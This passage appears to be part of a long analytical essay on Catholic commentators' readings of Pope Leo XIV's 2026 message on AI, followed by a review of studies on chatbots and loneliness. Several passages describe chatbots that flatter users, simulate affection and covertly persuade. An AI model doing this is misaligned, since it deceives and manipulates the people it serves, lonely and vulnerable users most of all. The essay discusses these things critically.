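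## Bishop Pompili, Father Dailey and other Catholic commentators

While the news agencies tried to summarise most of the January message, bishops, priests and columnists could pick one argument and build on it. Within two weeks, two bishops in north-eastern Italy had used it for talks on AI. The patriarch of Venice took up its themes in *Incontro su “L’Intelligenza Artificiale per l’economia e la società”* (Moraglia, 2026) when he opened a meeting on AI and the economy on 7 February. Domenico Pompili, the bishop of Verona, had already gone further, using the message to discuss what human thought is and who controls the internet. In the United States, Father Thomas Dailey turned it into advice for ordinary Catholics on their own habits. Pompili and Dailey agree with Leo throughout, but much of what they say is their own.

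### Pompili on natural intelligence

Pompili spoke on 29 January, five days after the message came out, to about thirty Comboni missionaries, members of a Catholic order founded for work in Africa. They were in Verona for their annual assembly, which that year was about communication. According to the Comboni Missionaries (2026), they had been discussing questions such as how to balance the print and digital editions of their magazines. Before the bishop arrived, the journalist Marco Damilano had told them by Zoom that extremely rich people with little tolerance for democracy often control the news.

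In *Custodire l'umano nell'era degli specchi digitali* ("Safeguarding the human in the age of digital mirrors"), Pompili (2026) rejects the idea that digital life is immaterial. People describe the web as a place, with sites, windows and a home, and he thinks they really do live there, under laws they rarely understand. He also argues that, paradoxically, AI is most valuable for helping us understand natural intelligence by contrast.

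Pompili draws part of the contrast from Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born German philosopher who argues that data have replaced things in people's lives. He quotes Han's remark that we no longer inhabit the earth and the sky but "Google Earth and the cloud". Pompili adds that the finger, the organ of choosing, has replaced the hand, the organ of work and action. In his view, someone who only taps and swipes has a consumer's freedom and ends up under surveillance. The smooth surface of a smartphone also suggests that life could be free of trouble, whereas real experience includes things that resist us and limits nobody wants to see.

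Pompili also says that human thought depends on emotion and does more than calculate and solve problems, because the world touches people before they grasp it. He describes goosebumps as the first image of thought and says AI doesn't get them. This too seems to come from Han, who in his book *Non-things* contrasts the hand with the finger and denies that a machine without goosebumps can think.

Finally, Pompili says that natural intelligence has purposes. AI can make predictions but has no notion of projecting itself into the future. Like writing or a sharpened flint, it gets its purposes from human beings. He is happy to leave calculating and remembering to machines. In his view, people want, hope and fear as animals do, but are distinct because they do so within a society that has a history and tools.

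Saying that machines only predict is no longer enough to support Pompili's argument about purpose, because an AI agent can pursue a goal through many steps and set itself smaller goals along the way. His argument is stronger if he means that the outcome doesn't matter to the machine, which has nothing to hope for or fear. He also asks who is responsible when an AI system harms or kills someone, and leaves the question open. His own account suggests that the people who supply the machine's purposes should answer for what it does.

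Leo XIV provides a starting point for this when he writes that the real question is what people can achieve, not what machines can do. But he never mentions natural intelligence, and he grounds human uniqueness in God, while Pompili grounds it in the body, the emotions and the will. Pompili's written text never mentions God, although he was a bishop talking to missionaries.

### From delegated thinking to the open web

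The second part of Pompili's talk is titled "Artificial Intelligence and the wisdom of the heart", as was Pope Francis's 2024 message. Here he closely follows Leo, repeating his warnings about AI as an all-knowing friend and an oracle, and about companies that could rewrite even the Church's history. Pompili says that "we are delegating too much" and that people who think they are gaining efficiency may be losing the slow effort of understanding.

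Pompili does change Leo's emphasis. He lists AI's false answers among the risks Leo identifies, "but above all the oligopoly of a few companies". Leo doesn't rank the dangers this way and spends only one short paragraph on the companies. Pompili also mentions oligopoly and delegating thought to AI together without explaining how they are connected. The most likely connection is that the more people let AI think for them, the more influence its few owners have over what they think.

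Pompili then turns to the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that human beings and their tools form each other. He quotes Stiegler's claim that the human "invents himself in technics" by inventing the tool. Pompili concludes that technology is neither good nor bad in itself but isn't neutral either, because it changes even honest makers and sensible users. The novelist Javier Cercas also denied that technology is neutral, but his reason was that its makers are responsible for it.

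Han's and Stiegler's views are hard to reconcile. The passages Pompili takes from Han describe screens cutting people off from a solid world they used to touch. But if Stiegler is right, tools have shaped human beings since the first flint, and there was never a natural intelligence untouched by technology to go back to. Pompili partly reconciles the two when he says that human wanting and hoping take place in a "technical, historical and social world". He would still need to explain why a smartphone damages our contact with reality when a flint or a book did not.

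Pompili advises silence at this point. He quotes Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945, on silence's power to clarify things and concentrate the mind on what is essential. Pompili wants people to use the silence to study and reflect, and he warns against a silence in which they close their eyes and let themselves become stupid. He says that most people don't know most of what there is to know about the digital world, and that fear can easily replace thought.

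The third part is barely about AI. In August 2010 the American technology magazine Wired declared on its cover that the Web was dead. Chris Anderson argued there that people were giving up free browsing for apps and social networks, which Pompili calls fences on the digital prairie. He says Wired exaggerated but foresaw how the big technology companies would divide the spoils. He connects their control of data with government interference and fake news, and cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. He also recalls the technology bosses lined up at Donald Trump's second inauguration. Pompili considers technology still "libertarian" but no longer "democratic", and believes freedom of speech depends on keeping the web open.

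None of this is in the message. The table separates what Pompili found there from what he brought to it:

| Subject | In Leo's message | Added by Pompili |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Uncritical reliance on AI wears down the ability to think | Han on data and things, emotion as part of thought, Bonhoeffer on silence |
| Technology | Digital innovation is "ambivalent" | Stiegler's view that tools form the people who use them |
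| Companies | A handful of firms can influence behaviour and rewrite history | Oligopoly as the main danger, Cambridge Analytica, the Trump inauguration |
| The web | Opaque algorithms choose what people see | The open web as a condition of free speech |

An open web would not solve the problem Leo describes, although Pompili's move from AI to the web is reasonable, since some of the same companies dominate both. People can consult a chatbot as an oracle through an ordinary browser, and AI developers have trained their models on material from the open web. Leo's complaint that masterpieces serve as training grounds for machines would therefore apply even if the web were fully open.

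Pompili's title echoes Leo's "world of mirrors", but his text never returns to mirrors and doesn't mention chatbots that act affectionate. He comes closest when he remarks that a tablet screen shields its user from another person's gaze and voice. The Comboni Missionaries report that he also urged them to "inhabit the network" instead of merely residing online, and cited Leo's closing appeal for faces and voices to speak for people again. Neither point is in the written version, so he evidently added them on the day.

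### Dailey and the right order of things

Father Thomas Dailey belongs to the Oblates of St Francis de Sales, a religious order named after the saint on whose feast Leo dated the message. He holds a chair of homiletics (the study of preaching) and social communications at Saint Charles Borromeo Seminary in the Archdiocese of Philadelphia. Dailey (2026) wrote *AI is not our friend* for The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper in Delaware, and the column is much plainer than Pompili's talk.

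Dailey reads the message through St Augustine. Leo belongs to the Augustinian order, and Dailey says that these roots lead the Pope to champion the "proper order of things". He doesn't explain the idea, which goes back to Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa who taught that people do wrong when they love good things in the wrong order. For example, a miser who prefers gold to justice is at fault, even though there is nothing wrong with gold itself. Applied to AI, this means that a chatbot can be a good tool and still do harm when someone uses it in place of a friend or a teacher.

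Leo XIV supports this reading only indirectly. He doesn't mention Augustine in the message, and Dailey's main evidence is a sentence saying that all innovation should be "oriented" towards communication as the deepest truth of humanity. Still, the idea of right order explains how Leo can warn about AI at such length without condemning it, and it fits his wish that people treat AI systems as tools. It works less well for his criticism of design, because Leo blames algorithms that platforms have built to reward quick emotions, while Augustine's miser can't blame the gold.

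According to Dailey, the message describes two disorders. One is reliance on AI as an omniscient "friend". As examples, he says people switch on GPS when they already know the way, trust the writing program Grammarly to catch their mistakes, and enjoy the voices of the assistants Alexa and Siri. He writes "we", including himself, which makes the column friendlier. But most of these habits are older than the chatbots Leo had in mind, and they are less serious. A driver who follows GPS relies on it only for a route, whereas Leo was worried about people who ask a machine for "all advice".

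To show what people lose through such reliance, Dailey quotes Leo's warning that surrendering imagination to machines would mean "hiding our faces and silencing our voices". He replaces the words about buried talents, which give Leo's religious reason for objecting, with an ellipsis. Without them, the quotation describes only a human loss, which is surprising in a column by a professor of preaching.

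The other disorder is the simulation of affection. Dailey calls this challenge "more visionary", because AI will seem more human as it improves, and he cites a survey of teenagers who enjoy talking to AI companions. He repeats Leo's warning about deception and quotes his sentence on damage to society. Unlike OutKick and Dunya News, Dailey separates this emotional concern from the intellectual one and gives them about equal space, which makes his column a better guide to what Leo says about chatbots.

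His answer is personal responsibility and education. He writes that most readers are not developers or regulators, but that everyone can cultivate "real" intelligence and learn to use AI with a purpose. He ends with a reply to his title, calling Leo a true friend on whom the Church and the world can rely. But Leo isn't their friend in the sense the message describes, where people meet and have to learn to deal with their differences, because his readers know the Pope only through documents and screens.

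### Who has to act

The two priests differ most on corporate power. Pompili considers it the greatest danger the message describes, and he returns to it when he discusses the web. Dailey doesn't mention the oligopoly. He names products made by several large companies, but only as conveniences that people depend on.

Dailey quotes Leo XIV's statement that "no one can elude personal responsibility" but leaves out the companies and lawmakers to whom Leo immediately applies it. A reader of the column would gather that responsibility falls mainly on users.

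Dailey could have used education to bring the companies back into the discussion. The literacy Leo wants includes understanding "the economic principles and models of the AI economy" and how they might change. Someone who learned this would know why a company might want a chatbot to hold a user's attention. Dailey concentrates on critical thinking and intentional use, which are also in the message but lead to fewer questions about business.

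Their audiences probably explain much of this. Pompili was speaking to magazine publishers who had just heard a journalist describe the power of rich owners. Dailey was writing a short column for readers who can't do much about the structure of the AI industry but can decide how to use their phones, though he could still have included a sentence about the companies.

Pompili told his listeners who holds the power but not what Leo wants done about it. He doesn't mention transparency about the design of AI models, labels on AI-generated content or regulation, and he mentions governments only as a source of interference. Neither man reports Leo's statement that regulation can protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, though CNN's report covered that point.

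Like Pompili, Roby Noris emphasises the industry. Writing in the magazine of Caritas Ticino, a Catholic charity in Italian-speaking Switzerland, he points out that Leo is American and so are the large companies that control AI. He therefore finds it unsurprising that the Pope pays special attention to the politics and economics of the subject. He adds that Big Tech's focus is certainly not the human person.

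### Hands, bodies and persuasion

Sister Hosea Rupprecht, associate director of the Pauline Center for Media Studies, puts more emphasis on the body. In her OSV News column *Preserving human voices and faces: 3 challenges from Pope Leo for World Communications Day*, she describes learning American Sign Language with a mobile app. The app taught her vocabulary, but she understood the language better only after joining a practice group, where signing with real people was clumsy, nerve-wracking and rewarding. She concludes that communication is "an embodied act".

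It is a good example, and it also widens the Pope's argument, though she doesn't say so. Leo's title mentions voices and faces, but people who sign communicate fully without a voice. If his point is that people should meet each other as whole persons, it applies to signing as much as to speech.

Rupprecht also recalls using an AI system to draft a prayer service, during which it told her that it would pray for her. She felt "warm and fuzzy" for a moment, then laughed. Few reports on the message contain such a clear example of what Leo means by simulated feeling. Rupprecht knew she was talking to an AI, and it still moved her briefly. Someone lonelier or less familiar with these systems might have taken the promise seriously.

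She reports Leo's requests less exactly. Leo asks media companies not to let attention-seeking algorithms prevail over their own commitment to the truth, but she says he wants people to design algorithms that seek the truth instead of capturing every second of attention. Her practical advice is to learn how algorithms work, spend time with people (perhaps by bringing back date night), and make something without technology, such as a haiku. Like Dailey's, her advice is for individuals, although she mentions that Leo wants developers and legislators to cooperate.

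In *Per una tecnologia in favore del bene comune*, published in the Vatican's newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, on 26 February 2026, Andrea Granelli proposes adding hands to the faces and voices that Leo wants to preserve. He argues that forgers concentrate on faces and voices because these identify a person, but that clumsy hands often reveal that a picture is AI-generated. He compares checking the hands to the method of Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century art historian who identified painters by small details, such as earlobes and fingers, that they repeated almost mechanically. This was already becoming outdated as practical advice, because image generators had become much better at hands. Granelli's comparison of good technology to a tool that a person grips and directs holds up better. He writes that such technology should strengthen people without replacing them.

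Granelli cites a passage in Plato's dialogue *Sophist* in which a visitor describes an art of using speeches to enchant young people who are still far from the truth, so that they think the speaker is the wisest of all. He says the passage could be the minutes of a meeting at an AI company. In his view, the ultimate aim of generative AI is less to produce knowledge than to build a language powerful enough to adapt to each user and persuade them that its answers are correct.

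Leo also says that chatbots are surprisingly good at covert persuasion, but he is describing an effect. Granelli goes too far in treating persuasion as the purpose of the whole technology, because developers also train their systems to solve mathematical problems and write working programs, where a persuasive wrong answer is useless. Granelli's warning still matters for questions that users can't check themselves, since they may have only a fluent answer to go on.

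Later in the article, Granelli calls technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both medicine and poison, and says that the blame lies with whoever administers it. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks about persuasion, because if companies build AI to persuade, the fault is in the technology before anyone uses it. Pompili avoids the problem by denying that everything depends on how each person uses a tool. Granelli does want readers to see both the "lights and shadows" of digital technology, which is similar to the "balanced vision" that the newspaper reportedly found in Leo, though Granelli doesn't use that phrase.

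### Love in Italy and voters in India

Ciacci also makes a theological argument, separate from the quotation he wrongly attributed to Leo. Christians believe that God is a Trinity, three persons in one God, and so is relationship by nature. Ciacci reasons that if human beings are made in the image of this God, relationships are part of what they are. He calls AI companionship a "parody of love" because it promises company without conflict and love without sacrifice. He writes that a chatbot is a sophisticated mirror, and that people who look for love in it become like it, as the Bible says of those who trust in idols.

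Ciacci's argument doesn't depend on the false quotation, since Leo does write that God made people in his image and does compare AI to mirrors. But the Trinitarian reasoning is Ciacci's own, and so is his claim that a real relationship requires freedom, the gift of oneself and "openness to life". In Catholic teaching, "openness to life" usually means a married couple's willingness to have children. If Ciacci means it that way, his definition would exclude not only relationships with chatbots but also friendship, which is the relationship Leo discusses.

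Ciacci and Rupprecht both complain that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. A company could build one that disagrees more often, which might well be better for its users, but it would not satisfy Ciacci, because a machine that contradicts someone still hasn't freely given anything of itself. He proposes personal and religious remedies, and asks nothing of the "techno-plutocrats" he criticises at the start of the article. He wants parents to protect their children from the ease of artificial relationships and to teach them the effort of real ones, including forgiveness after a quarrel. He says the only true answer to loneliness is Christ and the Church.

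Father Cedric Prakash, a Jesuit and human rights activist in Ahmedabad, gives the word "voices" a political meaning. Prakash (2026) asks how many Catholic communicators in India have written about a revision of the voter rolls that he says is disenfranchising millions of legitimate citizens. He asks the same about the treatment of minorities, Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples) and Dalits (whom the caste system treated as untouchable). He warns that AI can easily supply a point of view on such subjects, but that it may be manipulative and serve people in power. He wants communicators to go and find out for themselves.

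Prakash presents these questions as challenges that Leo poses, but Leo mentions neither India nor elections. Like PC Gamer, Prakash also wrongly says that Leo blames polarisation on AI, when Leo blames social media. Yet his application has a basis in the text. Leo regrets the decline of reporting from the places where events occur, wants AI literacy to reach marginalised people, and asks everyone to raise their voice "in defense of human persons". Most commentators read the message as a warning about machines that imitate voices, but Prakash worried more about people whose voices nobody reports, and he held Catholic journalists partly responsible.

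### Catholic criticism

None of these writers disputes anything in the January message, and substantive Catholic criticism is hard to find. The nearest example concerns a later event, the official presentation of Leo's encyclical in May. Daily Compass' *Il papa e il miliardario ateo* objects to the presence there of a guest with a stake in the AI model Claude and questions whether such an occasion was the right place to give the AI industry a platform.

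## The studies of chatbots and loneliness that commentators cited

Leo XIV cites no research in the January message, so commentators who wanted evidence about chatbots and loneliness supplied their own. The Daily Mail's article on AI girlfriends cited an OpenAI study and a warning from researchers at University College London. Father Dailey quoted a survey of American teenagers, and Ciacci referred to the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. At least two of the other three sources seem to rely partly on the survey Dailey quoted. None of the four shows that chatbots make people lonely. Better evidence from later in 2026 suggests a small effect.

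### The OpenAI study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 981 people, which fits the Daily Mail's "more than 980 ChatGPT users". Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, along with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, as well as contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

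People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day with it, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. More than 70 percent had never used a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI.

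Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so they warn that it may have caused neither change. Holidays or the time of year could also explain both.

### Why heavy use and loneliness can go together

Two invented participants, Anna and Ben, both start with a loneliness score of 2.2, about the average in the study. Anna talks to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and finishes at 2.6, while Ben talks to it for four minutes a day and finishes at 2.2. The extra 16 minutes may have made Anna lonelier, perhaps because she would otherwise have phoned a friend. But suppose her boyfriend left her in the second week, which made her lonely and also gave her empty evenings and a reason to talk to ChatGPT. Her scores would be the same, although the chatbot had done her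 no harm.

Comparing people who started out equally lonely doesn't solve this problem, because the break-up came later. Random assignment would solve it. If researchers tossed a coin to decide who talked for 20 minutes and who talked for four, break-ups would be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in loneliness at the end would probably come from the extra minutes.

Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang asks whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness, and says that further research is needed.

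Random assignment allowed the researchers to compare designs. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own. The differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04. They are also not purely experimental results, because they adjust for amount of use, which the assignment itself affected. People with a voice chatbot talked for longer, and adjusting for such a difference can bring back the kind of bias that random assignment removes.

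### The survey of teenagers

The warning from University College London is probably an article by Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour in the 2025 Christmas issue of The BMJ, a British medical journal. In BMJ Group's press release, *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds*, they say that "we might be witnessing" young people learning to bond with things that lack human-like empathy. They suggest that doctors ask patients about problematic chatbot use, and they call for studies of how common the risks are. The press release labels the article as feature and opinion, without external peer review.

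Their figures on teenagers match those in the survey Dailey quoted, by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on children's use of media. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the answers of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom the research organisation NORC surveyed in April and May 2025. About two thirds came from a randomly recruited panel and the rest from a commercial one. NORC weighted the answers to represent the country's teenagers and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

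Dailey wrote that about a third of teenagers nationwide find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. The survey supports this. The exact figure is 31 percent, and it refers to all the teenagers, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion. Some of the survey's other figures refer only to users:

| Answer | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with companions are less satisfying than with friends | 67% | All teenagers |
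| About equally satisfying | 21% | All teenagers |
| More satisfying | 10% | All teenagers |
| Use companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% | All teenagers |
| Have chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation | 33% | Users |
| Spend more time with friends than with companions | 80% | Users |

The 31 percent figure is hard to interpret because it covers everyone, including teenagers who have never talked to a companion and can only guess how satisfying it would be. Robb and Mann do not give a separate figure for users. The share among users would be about 43 percent if only users gave that answer, and 31 percent if non-users were just as likely to give it.

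Dailey's sentence also combines two different answers. Only one teenager in ten preferred talking to a companion, and two thirds found it less satisfying, which Dailey doesn't mention. Others made worse mistakes with the same survey. Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025) reports that 31 percent of teenagers find companions *more* satisfying than people, three times the true figure. The BMJ press release gives the one-in-ten figure correctly, but reports that one in three "would choose" a companion for a serious conversation. In the survey, a third of *users* had done so at some point, and about half of them only once or twice.

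Robb and Mann asked users why they talked to AI companions but did not measure loneliness. Entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons, and fewer than one in ten said that it helped them feel less lonely. They also warn that some teenagers may have counted ordinary uses of AI, such as help with homework, as companion use, although the questionnaire excluded such uses. Even so, Robb told Education Week (2025), "it's likely still a lot of kids".

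### Ciacci's reference to Brookings

Ciacci writes that, according to Brookings, the numbers on youth loneliness are alarming, but he gives no figures. He adds that young people who use AI as an emotional companion develop unrealistic expectations of real relationships and enter a "cycle of dependence" that gradually isolates them. He also mentions, without naming a source, teenagers in Japan who rejected human contact in favour of virtual partners.

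His article links to an NPR story from 14 January 2026, the day Brookings released *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, a long report on AI in education, so he probably meant that report. In it, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues call their method a premortem, an attempt to work out what could go wrong before it does. They reviewed more than 400 articles and studies and drew on interviews, focus groups and consultations in 50 countries. They list increased loneliness as a risk of AI, but they did not follow a group of young people to see whether chatbots made them lonelier. In their slides on the report, they cite the Common Sense Media survey to support the point about changing social habits.

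Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praises the report's breadth but criticises it for not weighing evidence systematically. The adults in the study worried more than the students. According to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*, nearly one in five teachers raised concerns about student well-being, while 7 percent of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. The researchers thought students might not be emotionally dependent, or might be unable to recognise that they were.

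Ciacci's remark about unrealistic expectations resembles an argument in the report. *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the concern in the report that companions simulate friendship without requiring anyone to negotiate, be patient or sit with discomfort. But Ciacci does not allow for cases like that of girls in Afghanistan who cannot attend school, for whom the report calls chatbots an "educational and emotional lifeline".

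*What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*, another Brookings publication, cites a 2023 survey in which 45 percent of American high school students did not feel close to people at school. It also reports that 53 percent of Irish 13-year-olds had three or fewer close friends, up from 41 percent a decade earlier. Neither figure is about chatbots, and much of the decade in the Irish comparison had passed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to the article, it is unclear whether chatbots contribute to loneliness or attract people who already want emotional connection, but Ciacci, who cites Brookings, is much more certain.

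### What happened when people stopped using AI

The most useful experiment came out ten months after the message, too late for any of the commentators to cite. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

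Loneliness fell a tenth of a standard deviation further in the group that stopped for two weeks, enough to move an average participant from being less lonely than 50 percent of the others to being less lonely than about 54 percent. People in this group also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the control group, although only 442 participants answered that survey. Their mood and general well-being had not improved.

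Zhao and colleagues chose at random who would stop using AI, so a break-up like Anna's cannot easily explain the result. But participants knew they had stopped, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The one-day group reduces this problem without removing it.

The results also complicate the finding about heavy use. The people who used AI most each day did not benefit most from stopping, as they should have if every extra minute with a chatbot made people lonelier. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines.

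Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI system. Practical use of chatbots may therefore add to loneliness, because people who can get an answer from a machine have less need to ask one another.

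### Companions over a year

Studies of companionship have followed people for longer but have not controlled who used a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science in 2026, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. This let them examine both whether loneliness came before chatbot use and whether chatbot use came before loneliness.

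The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company later felt lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but their chatbot use did not predict a further loss of connection. Folk and Dunn think there may be a cycle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier, but they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to chatbots, but more surprising that they then become lonelier.

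Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people much closer to those Leo had in mind. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense or personal use had lower well-being at the second survey and spent less time with people in person. The researchers think the lost time with people largely explains the lower well-being. But they measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey, so they can't show which came first. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey.

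Members of the same Stanford team had earlier found that the link varies widely between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that they surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come to the app for companionship. Intense users who took pride in the technology or found it meaningful tended to do well. The result for isolated users fits Leo's concern for "the most vulnerable", but people with few friends may also be unhappier for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

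### Evidence that companions help

Several experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the Journal of Consumer Research, found signs in app reviews that companions eased loneliness, then confirmed this in an experiment. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which the well-being of college students with a wellness companion improved compared with that of students who had no app.

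The same review also includes a study in which people who texted a companion chatbot every day became less lonely, but people who texted a randomly chosen fellow participant improved more. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

These results conflict less with the findings about harm than they seem to. A lonely person who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos may feel better after talking to an AI companion, while someone who would otherwise have called a friend may be worse off. Companions could also help people within a session or over a few weeks but harm them over a year, if the comfort leads them to make less effort with others. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research pointing to both effects.

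### Are chatbots "hidden architects of our emotional states"?

Leo writes only that overly affectionate chatbots *can* become "hidden architects of our emotional states", which is easier to support than a claim that they usually do. The experiments on companion chatbots show that they can change how people feel. The best evidence is of people feeling better, but that would not answer Leo's objection, because he thinks the simulated relationship is deceptive even when it is pleasant. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how emotional reliance on a companion can gradually deepen, much as it does in close human relationships.

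There is less evidence that a chatbot's affection causes the harm. The closest test was Fang and colleagues' engaging voice chatbot. At equal amounts of use, people who talked to it became less emotionally dependent than those who typed. But the text chatbot gave empathetic replies slightly more often than the engaging voice did, so the study did not really compare a warm chatbot with a cold one. A direct test would randomly assign people to more or less affectionate versions of the same companion for several months.

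The survey of Character.AI users gives some support to the word "hidden". Fewer than 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chats that 244 users shared with the researchers, more than 80 percent of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. Many users evidently relied on chatbots for company more than they realised or were willing to admit. A chatbot could therefore plausibly influence their feelings without their noticing, though the researchers did not test this.

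The evidence is stronger for Leo's related concern that people will let AI systems replace relationships with others. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of one another when they gave up AI. But most of those participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, with little affection involved. The regulation Leo wants against emotional attachment would not help someone who asks ChatGPT how to mend a tap instead of ringing a parent.

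## How the message was read again in May 2026

Leo XIV published his message for World Communications Day in January, nearly four months before the day itself. In March, he applied its chatbot warning to children in a letter to a newspaper. Between 16 and 25 May, the Vatican announced a commission on AI, held a conference named after the message and released Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic writers who returned to the message that month mostly began with human dignity, while secular journalists soon had the much longer encyclical to write about.

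### The March letter about children

In January Leo wrote that the imitation of human feelings was deceptive "particularly for the most vulnerable", without explaining whom he meant. The Catholic news site Aleteia (2026) reports that on 22 March he wrote about one such group, children, in a letter to Marco Girardo, the director of Avvenire, a daily newspaper linked to the Italian bishops' conference. In the letter, written for the thirtieth anniversary of Popotus, the paper's weekly children's supplement, Leo warned against letting children believe that chatbots could be their best friends or an oracle of all knowledge.

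He also made different people responsible for preventing this. In January he proposed regulation as the remedy for emotional attachment to chatbots. In March, Victoria Cardiel (2026) reports for EWTN News, he used an anniversary letter to a children's paper to ask adults to "safeguard" childhood, and told parents and teachers that in the age of AI "we all need ongoing education". He may still have supported regulation, since such a letter would be an unusual place to propose a law.

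Both outlets led with chatbots, although Leo wrote about much else. He told the young readers that they could help adults see the beauty of the world, praised the courage to ask forgiveness, and wrote that the eyes of children in war might convert people. Catholic journalists made the same choice in March that CNN had made in January, probably because popes often lament war, so a pope telling children that a chatbot is not their friend was more newsworthy.

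In hindsight, the letter makes Lamb's and Guzik's January references to Megan Garcia and her son look more apt. The message barely mentions children, but by March Leo was clearly thinking about them. Nothing in the letter supports the Daily Mail's version, in which he was pleading with young men about girlfriends.

### The commission and the day itself

On 16 May, the day after Leo signed the encyclical, the Vatican announced that he had approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to the essay *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the commission brings together seven Vatican institutions that take turns coordinating its work. Leo created it by a rescript, a written record of a decision a pope makes during an audience.

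Leo wrote in the January message that no sector could steer AI alone. The commission applies that idea only among Vatican institutions, so it falls short of the wider cooperation he had in mind.

On 17 May, after the Regina Caeli, the midday prayer that popes lead on Sundays in the Easter season, Leo mentioned World Communications Day. He encouraged forms of communication that are "always respectful of the truth of the human person", as translated in *Are We Still Listening?*, an article on the website of Australia's Catholic military diocese. *AI, Pope Leo*, an English page from the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that is labelled as translated by AI, has "the truth of man". Leo added that all technological innovation should be directed towards this truth. The message ends with almost the same thought, but there he calls communication itself "the deepest truth of humanity". In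 his 17 May remarks he did not mention chatbots, and he went on to discuss the Church's week for the care of creation and the harm that wars had done to that cause.

Some writers reported the January message in May as if it were new. *Pope Leo urges faithful to preserve human faces, voices in AI-driven age* (2026), published by The Flame, a student publication at the University of Santo Tomas in Manila, reports that the Pope "urged the faithful to protect human dignity" as the Church marked World Communications Day. It opens with the danger of losing the human face and voice, then quotes Leo's statement that faces and voices are sacred. Prakash, writing from India on 22 May, correctly dated the message to January but put World Communications Day in 2025. He took the message's main point to be that communication must be human.

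Both therefore start roughly where Leo does. The feast day was already a reason to publish them, so they had less need than a January news report to feature something surprising from the text.

### What the conference made of the message

The Dicastery for Communication and the Dicastery for Culture and Education held the conference with the John XXIII Foundation on 21 May at the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome. They named it after the message and based the programme on its text. The morning covered simulated relationships and simulated reality, the subject of the message's second part, and the afternoon covered Leo's three pillars of responsibility, cooperation and education.

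The fullest accounts come from Vatican News, which belongs to one of the organisers. *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities* (de Carvalho, 2026) covers the morning and gives the morning's title as "To be or not to be", where Leo had written "To be or to pretend to be". The error, which may be de Carvalho's or the programme's, replaces a phrase about deception with a line from *Hamlet*.

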